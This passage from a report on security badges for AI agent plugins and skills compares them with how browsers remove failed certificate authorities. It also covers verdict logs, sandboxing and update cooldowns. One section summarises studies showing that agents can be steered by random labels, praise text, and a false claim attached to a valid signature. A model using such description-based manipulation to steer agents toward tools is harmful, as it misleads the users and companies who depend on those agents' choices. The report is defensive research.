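Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year. According to SecurityWeek (2025), Chrome rejects certificates that the two authorities issued after July 31, 2025, but earlier ones remained valid.

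A more urgent case arose on October 17, 2026, when a researcher reported that the Indian authority eMudhra had generated the keys for eight of its intermediate CAs with almost no randomness. Anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates, which the researcher proved by signing a short message with all eight keys. Six of the eight CAs could vouch for any website.

Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight intermediates that day, according to the incident site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Apple followed on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. The keys had been recoverable since April 2025, but the logs contained no certificates from these intermediates, so browsers that require log timestamps would have rejected any forged certificate.

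Many other programs don't require them. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) warns that command-line tools on the Mac, including git and curl, could still accept the compromised certificates until a later software update. Coding agents use git to fetch plugins and curl to download files, so an attacker who could redirect an agent's connection might have been able to pose as GitHub to these tools, though there is no report that anyone did. Sectigo had cross-signed the six website intermediates, so blocking eMudhra's root alone would have left a second chain of trust in place, as with DigiNotar.

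eMudhra then decided to leave the website certificate business. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) gives the company's first estimate that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. Chrome removed one of its root certificates and later announced that it would stop accepting new certificates under the other. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the problem was limited to the eight keys. Google had no proof of further weak keys, but it put the burden of proof on the issuer.

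Some removals are routine. Mozilla commits in *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* to withdrawing website trust from any root whose key is more than 15 years old. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Chrome will start showing warnings for sites that depend on certain CA keys of one type. Planned changes like these give website operators practice at replacing certificates before an emergency.

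### How browser makers choose a method

| Issuer | Reason | What browsers rejected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Break-in of unknown extent, with attacks under way | Everything | Days |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Poor supervision and false certificates | Everything, in stages | 21 months from first report to the last step in Chrome |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking | New certificates only | Four and a half months' notice |
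| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated rule-breaking | New certificates only | About two months' notice |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Guessable keys | The affected intermediates and one root, then new certificates under the other root | Same day for the intermediates in Chrome and Firefox |

Browser makers act at once when an attacker can already forge certificates, and more slowly when the main worry is what the issuer might do next. The issuer's size also affects how quickly they act. DigiNotar was small outside the Netherlands, so a browser maker elsewhere could remove it with little disruption to its own users. A large issuer that behaved equally badly would probably get more time, and it knows this. Shorter certificate lifetimes weaken that advantage because existing certificates expire sooner. If browsers reject only new certificates, existing ones could last up to 200 days under today's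 limit, or up to 47 days under the limit that starts in 2029.

Browser makers decide whether to remove a certificate authority, and they don't need a court's permission. A commenter on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement complained that it was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". Veditz of Mozilla replied that no authority has a right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagree can choose another browser. That reply was more persuasive for DigiNotar than it would be for an authority that all the major browsers reject, since that authority can no longer sell certificates for public websites. Mozilla and Chrome publish their reasons and discuss many cases on open mailing lists. In 2017 Google noted that Apple and Microsoft did not announce such changes in advance.

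Customers bear much of the burden when an issuer is removed. Even when the new certificate is free, as it was for Symantec's customers, someone has to install and test it. DigiNotar went bankrupt, so its customers could expect little help from it. Their main protection was that they could buy equivalent certificates from other CAs.

### When nobody can remove the issuer

SOC 2 reports have no root store. After the allegations against Delve, which it denies, each company that had accepted a Delve-linked report had to decide for itself whether to keep relying on the report. Some of Delve's customers changed auditors, but that did not cancel the old reports. If a bank had filed one in 2025, no software would alert it that the report was in doubt.

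An issuer can also leave a scheme before it has certified anything. The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary government label for the security of smart home devices, such as cameras and baby monitors. In December 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose UL Solutions, a large product-testing company, as lead administrator, to recommend tests and coordinate the other companies that would award the label. The FCC's chairman later began investigating the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025.

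No product carried the mark yet, but the FCC had to find a new leader before the other companies could start, and manufacturers that had planned to use the mark had to wait. AIUC-1 depends even more on a single company, AIUC. If AIUC closed, its auditors could not renew certificates. A scheme can prepare for this by naming a successor and giving it copies of the test methods and records.

### Who could do the browser's job for AI tools

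Browser makers can remove a CA because their software checks every certificate automatically and a website can get an equivalent certificate elsewhere. The makers of agent programs are in the best position to do the same for plugins and skills. Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and OpenClaw could each publish a list of the issuers their agents accept, along with the rules for joining it and the reasons for each removal. An employer could shorten the list for its own machines, as companies already do with CAs.

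An agent maker that runs its own marketplace would have to decide whether to remove itself as an issuer. Google has the same conflict of interest, since it runs both Chrome and a large certificate authority. That conflict is tolerable partly because Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make their own decisions, and outsiders would notice if Chrome alone still trusted a Google authority that the others had removed. Agent makers could check one another in this way only if they accepted attestations from the same issuers. At present each mostly relies on its own marketplace, so the company that should remove a failed issuer may be that issuer.

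For audits of whole companies, large buyers and insurers have the most influence. They could agree to reject new reports from a named firm after a set date, though they may need advice on competition law if they coordinate a boycott. The authorities that license accountants can also stop a firm from signing reports, but their investigations usually take months or years.

Replacing verdicts would be harder than replacing certificates. A CA can check control of a domain in seconds, but a new reviewer has to examine each tool again. If an issuer failed after approving 10,000 plugins, re-examining them at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks. The marketplace could start with the 1,000 riskiest, which would take about four weeks, and show a warning on the rest. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, re-examining all 10,000 would cost $100,000, or $10 per verdict. The marketplace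 could require each issuer to deposit that amount in advance for every verdict, because an issuer that has just collapsed may be unable to pay.

A marketplace could also have two independent issuers examine its riskiest tools from the start. If one of them failed, those tools would still have a valid verdict, and the marketplace could remove the failed issuer without waiting for replacements.

### A public log of verdicts

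Sigstore logs software signatures, and a similar log could hold verdicts on AI tools. Each entry would need the hash of the tool, the exact claim, the issuer, the method and scanner version, the date and the result. Later entries would record any withdrawals and the reasons for them. Agents would refuse a verdict without a timestamp from the log, so that an intruder with an issuer's key could not secretly approve a plugin. The timestamps would also let agent makers reject only the verdicts that an issuer gave after a certain date.

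Issuers would also have to log each examination before it starts, and record refusals as well as approvals, to expose forum shopping. An entry with no result after a month would prompt questions. Publishers may object that a refusal based on a false alarm would stay on the public record forever, so the log should also show successful appeals. For unreleased or private tools, the issuer could log only a hash made with a secret random value and reveal that value if a dispute arose.

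Errors would be harder to spot than in Certificate Transparency. Google knows which certificates it has requested, so it can recognise a false one. A plugin's publisher can similarly recognise a verdict on a release it never made, which might be the first sign of a stolen account. But when an issuer wrongly calls a malicious plugin "benign", its publisher has no reason to complain, and nobody else can spot the error from the entry alone. Somebody has to examine the plugin again to find it, so the log would need to link to a stored copy of each public tool.

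Researchers could still use the log to count how often each issuer refuses, compare its verdicts with other issuers' verdicts on the same hash, and look for an issuer that approves hundreds of tools in a day. DeepDelver needed a leak to make such comparisons.

Someone also has to be responsible for reading the log, as Cloudflare's experience shows. A marketplace could automatically alert publishers to every new entry under their names and pay outsiders who prove a verdict false. At least two organisations that issue no verdicts should run copies of the log, so that one operator's failure doesn't force agents to choose between blocking every new tool and accepting unpublished verdicts.

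## Deciding how far to rely on a badge

Until agents check issuers automatically, the person installing a tool has to decide how far to trust its badge. The answers to these seven questions, if they exist, are usually on the tool's listing or the issuer's website.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What does the badge claim? | One checkable statement, such as "a scan found no known malware" | "Safe" or "trusted", with no definition |
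| Which version does it cover? | A hash that matches the copy on offer | Only the tool's name |
| Who issued it? | A named issuer that publishes its refusals and mistakes | The maker, or nobody in particular |
| Who paid? | The marketplace, or the maker at a flat fee | The maker, and only if the tool passed |
| When did the issuer examine the tool? | After the current version came out | A recent badge with no examination date |
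| How can the issuer withdraw it? | The agent checks a list and stops the tool | The listing disappears but installed copies keep running |
| What happens if it is wrong? | The tool can reach little, and the issuer pays | The tool can reach passwords or email, and nobody pays |

Few badges cover every question. ClawHub's scan results, for example, include a hash and a date, but the verdict "benign" is vague. Buyers can largely answer the last question themselves, and that answer should decide how carefully they check the others. They should refuse a plugin that reads payroll records if the other answers are missing. A style guide with no scripts, on a machine with no private data, does not need the same care.

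### Do people notice badges?

Browsers used to show a company's name beside the web address if its site had an extended validation certificate. Visitors to a fake copy of a bank's site were supposed to notice that the name was missing. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this at Google by hiding the name from a random 1% of Chrome users and comparing two weeks of their data with data from another 1% who still saw it. Each group had millions of users.

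Hiding the name made almost no difference. People submitted forms at nearly the same rate (43.49% with the name hidden and 43.45% with it shown) and were about as willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. People who saw the name opened the panel behind it more often, but they rarely did anything there, so some of those clicks may have been accidents. Among the 20 most visited sites with such certificates, only one showed a clear drop in visits when the name was hidden.

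The experiment used genuine sites, so it can't show what people would do at a fake site with an odd address, where a missing name might add to their suspicion. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people a PayPal or HSBC login page, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company's name. At most 8% of any group remarked on the code. When people explained why they felt comfortable, they almost never mentioned the company's name, but they often mentioned the padlock or "https", which phishing sites display about as often as honest ones.

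In September 2019, Chrome 77 moved the name into the panel behind the padlock. Chromium's main reason was the research, but it added that the badge took up space and could show confusing names, such as "Intuit Inc." for the finance site mint.com. It also conceded that no single study proved the badge useless. Apple had made a similar change in 2018, and Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* reported that Firefox would follow in October 2019. The PKI Consortium (2019), an industry group whose members include sellers of these certificates, called the change a mistake and urged browser makers to find better ways to show the information.

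Thompson and colleagues recommend interrupting people with warnings rather than reassuring them with badges. A marketplace following this advice would stop the installation of a tool that fails its checks, since users may not notice a missing badge. The warnings also have to be rare, and ClawHub's "suspicious" label is too common, appearing on more than a third of skills.

### Agents are easier to impress

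AI agents respond to badges much more strongly than Chrome's users did. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and attached an "Overall Pick" label to products at random, so the label contained no information about quality. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the label raised the share to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

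Those agents were buying things like staplers and toothpaste, but agents that choose tools have a similar weakness. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models by having each choose between two tools based on their descriptions. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, including "Vouched for by well-known software architects", raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification did no better than a single superlative. Praise also led the smaller model to choose tools whose limits were too low for the job 51% of the time, up from 16%.

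A genuine signature can make a false statement more convincing. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had a coding agent choose between two software packages, one of which had a description falsely stating that the other was no longer being developed. The agent chose the package with the false description in all 72 trials. When the researchers attached a valid signature to that package, the agent still chose it in 69 of 72. In half its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature proved only who had published the package. Across 13 other agents, the trick worked in about half of decisions, with some models almost never fooled and others almost always.

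None of these experiments tested a malware verdict, and nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether such badges lead people to install more skills. The results are still a good reason not to let the model decide how far to trust a badge. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words did not help either, because Louck and colleagues' agent repeated the label but still accepted the claim. It is safer for ordinary software to check the attestations first and show the agent only the tools that pass.

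### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a malicious skill would cost a company $50,000, mostly to investigate the theft and replace passwords. By Liu and colleagues' count, a skill picked at random has about a 0.16% chance of being malicious, so the expected loss is 0.0016 × $50,000, or $80. In the earlier example, a pass from a good scanner lowered the chance to about 0.012%, which cuts the expected loss to about $6. A scan that costs less than a dollar therefore reduces the expected loss by about $74, even though the scanner makes mistakes.

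This calculation assumes that the scanner's mistakes are accidental. An intruder who controls the issuer can approve any malicious tool, so a pass no longer lowers the risk. Let *k* be the chance that an intruder controls the issuer, *a* the chance that the tool is the intruder's if so, *p* the chance that an approved tool is malicious otherwise, and *L* the loss if the tool is malicious. The expected loss is (1 − *k*)*pL* + *kaL*. If *k* is 1% and *a* is 10%, the expected loss is about $56. Of that, $50 comes from the possible break-in, so a more accurate scanner would reduce only the other $6.

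The losses would also arrive together. If 1,000 companies each install one skill that an honest scanner has passed, the chance that even one of them gets a malicious skill is only about 11%. But if an intruder approves a malicious update to a skill that all 1,000 use, automatic updates could deliver it to every company within hours, for a total loss of $50 million. An insurer that priced its policies for scattered losses might not be able to pay.

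Something similar happened in March 2026 to Trivy, the security scanner that LiteLLM's developers blamed for their first breach. *Lessons from the Spring 2026 OSS Incidents* reports that an attacker moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code and released a tampered copy of the scanner. Projects that selected the add-on by one of those labels could run the attacker's code the next time they scanned their software. Cisco Talos advises companies to keep an inventory of the software they use. For AI tools, the inventory should also record which issuer approved each one, so a company knows what to disable if an issuer fails.

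### Limiting what a tool can reach

Limited permissions and sandboxes reduce the loss, so they help whether or not the verdict is right. A sandbox with no passwords or customer data might cut the loss in the example from $50,000 to $2,000.

| Expected loss from one skill | Full access | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | $80 | $3.20 |
| Passed a scan by a sound issuer | $6 | $0.24 |
| Passed a scan, with a 1% chance that an intruder controls the issuer | $56 | $2.24 |

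An unscanned skill in the sandbox is less risky than a scanned one with full access. The $2,000 figure is an assumption, and it would be far too low for some tools. An email tool has to read messages and connect to the internet, so postmark-mcp could have copied its users' email from inside a sandbox.

Many skills could do serious damage if someone misused them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found signs that half could run commands and 13% could reach passwords or keys. Of the 1,621 skills whose powers exposed users to the most risk, 1,306 had a benign verdict. Those verdicts were probably right about the developers' intentions, since the researchers read 140 skills with benign verdicts in full and found no missed threats. The figures come from a scanner that no outsider has evaluated. Its maker, Metano Labs, employs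 three of the five researchers.

Listing tools in a skill's header does not limit the skill to those tools. In Claude Code, the list lets the agent use them without asking and leaves every other tool available. Only 770 of 6,061 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. Users therefore have to set limits in the agent itself. A good first step is to avoid giving any one skill both access to passwords and an open internet connection, a combination that Pandey and colleagues found in 397 skills.

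Narrow permissions require more of the user's attention. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that people who have to approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill soon approve everything without reading it. Sandboxes can reduce this problem because the agent needs to ask only before acting outside them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Somebody still has to decide which files and addresses to allow, and a tool that needs more access will fail until they change the settings.

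### Waiting before installing a new version

Attacks on popular software packages are often over within hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing login details in September 2025. The attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for roughly two hours, so anyone who waited a day before updating would have avoided them. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week.

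In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to the packages a project uses. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that security fixes are exempt, which removes much of the downside of waiting. Few projects had chosen to wait on their own. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned the feature on in its first ten months. Most of the waits they set were seven days long.

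A week's wait works less well for AI add-ons and browser extensions:

| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack packages, 2026 | About 20 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | About two hours | Yes |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Nine days | No |
| Paperclip skills, 2026 | Three weeks | No |
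| Urban VPN, 2025 | Five months | No |

Researchers and automated scanners watch the major package registries closely, but fewer seem to watch skills. Until that changes, a company might wait a month before installing new versions of skills that can access passwords. Waiting doesn't protect against an MCP server whose operator changes it remotely. GitHub also warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

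*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that the method relies on other people installing the malicious version first. The wait is also easy to bypass by accident, for example by installing a package outside the project where it applies. The essay proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it, much as the Debian operating system does for 2 to 10 days before a package enters its "testing" version. This would protect everyone, including people who never change a setting. The free-rider objection is weaker when scanners find the malware before it harms anyone. Even so, an agent marketplace could easily adopt the proposal, since ClawHub already holds releases until its scans finish.

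### Approved lists and home-made skills

A company can also restrict its agents to a private list of tools that its own staff have reviewed. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) describes one such product, which offers public and internal plugins from a single marketplace, fixed at versions the company chooses. If a public issuer fails, new malicious versions do not reach the company's agents until someone approves them.

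The main drawback is the labour. A list of 50 plugins that each change once a month needs 600 reviews a year, or 100 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers save time by copying the marketplace's verdict, the company still adopts the marketplace's mistakes, only later. Nobody appears to have compared how often companies with and without such lists suffer attacks, so the case for the lists rests mainly on reasoning.

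Writing a skill in-house removes the need to trust a stranger's instructions. This is often practical, because nearly half the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined were guidance, reference material or style guides with no measurable exposure. More complex skills take longer to write and maintain, and they may still depend on other people's code. Of the 2,871 skills that relied on outside packages or similar components, 2,830 had at least one such component that was not pinned to a specific version. A company that asks an AI agent to draft its skills should check the draft for made-up web addresses.

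### False confidence and large vendors

A badge does harm if it leads people to drop a better precaution. In the example above, a company that skips the sandbox because a skill has passed a scan raises its expected loss from $3.20 to $6, or to $56 if the issuer might be compromised. The same problem arose when security products checked drivers less closely because Microsoft had signed them.

Certification can also favour large vendors because much of its cost is fixed. A $20,000 certificate costs a vendor with 10,000 customers $2 per customer, but costs one with 20 customers $1,000 per customer. A volunteer who gives a tool away has no income to cover the fee. AI shopping agents could widen the gap. Allouah and colleagues estimated that a seller with the "Overall Pick" label could raise its price by 65% to 138%, depending on the model, and still sell as much to those agents. If AI tools followed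 the same pattern, a badge that only large vendors could afford would help them charge more.

Most people can't examine a tool themselves. Without badges they would probably rely on famous names and download counts, which favour large vendors even more than badges do. Popularity is also an unreliable guide to safety. On one marketplace, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 5.8% of the skills with the fewest stars and 6.6% of those with the most. On ClawHub the rate fell from 4.6% among the least downloaded skills to 2.0% among the most downloaded, but the sample was too small to establish a steady trend.

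If a credible check is free, it may help an unknown author more than it helps a famous company. Automated scans of every release are free, and they help even users who keep the tool in a sandbox. Paid certificates for whole agents are more open to objection, because small makers may not be able to afford them and buyers may take them as approval of everything the agent does.
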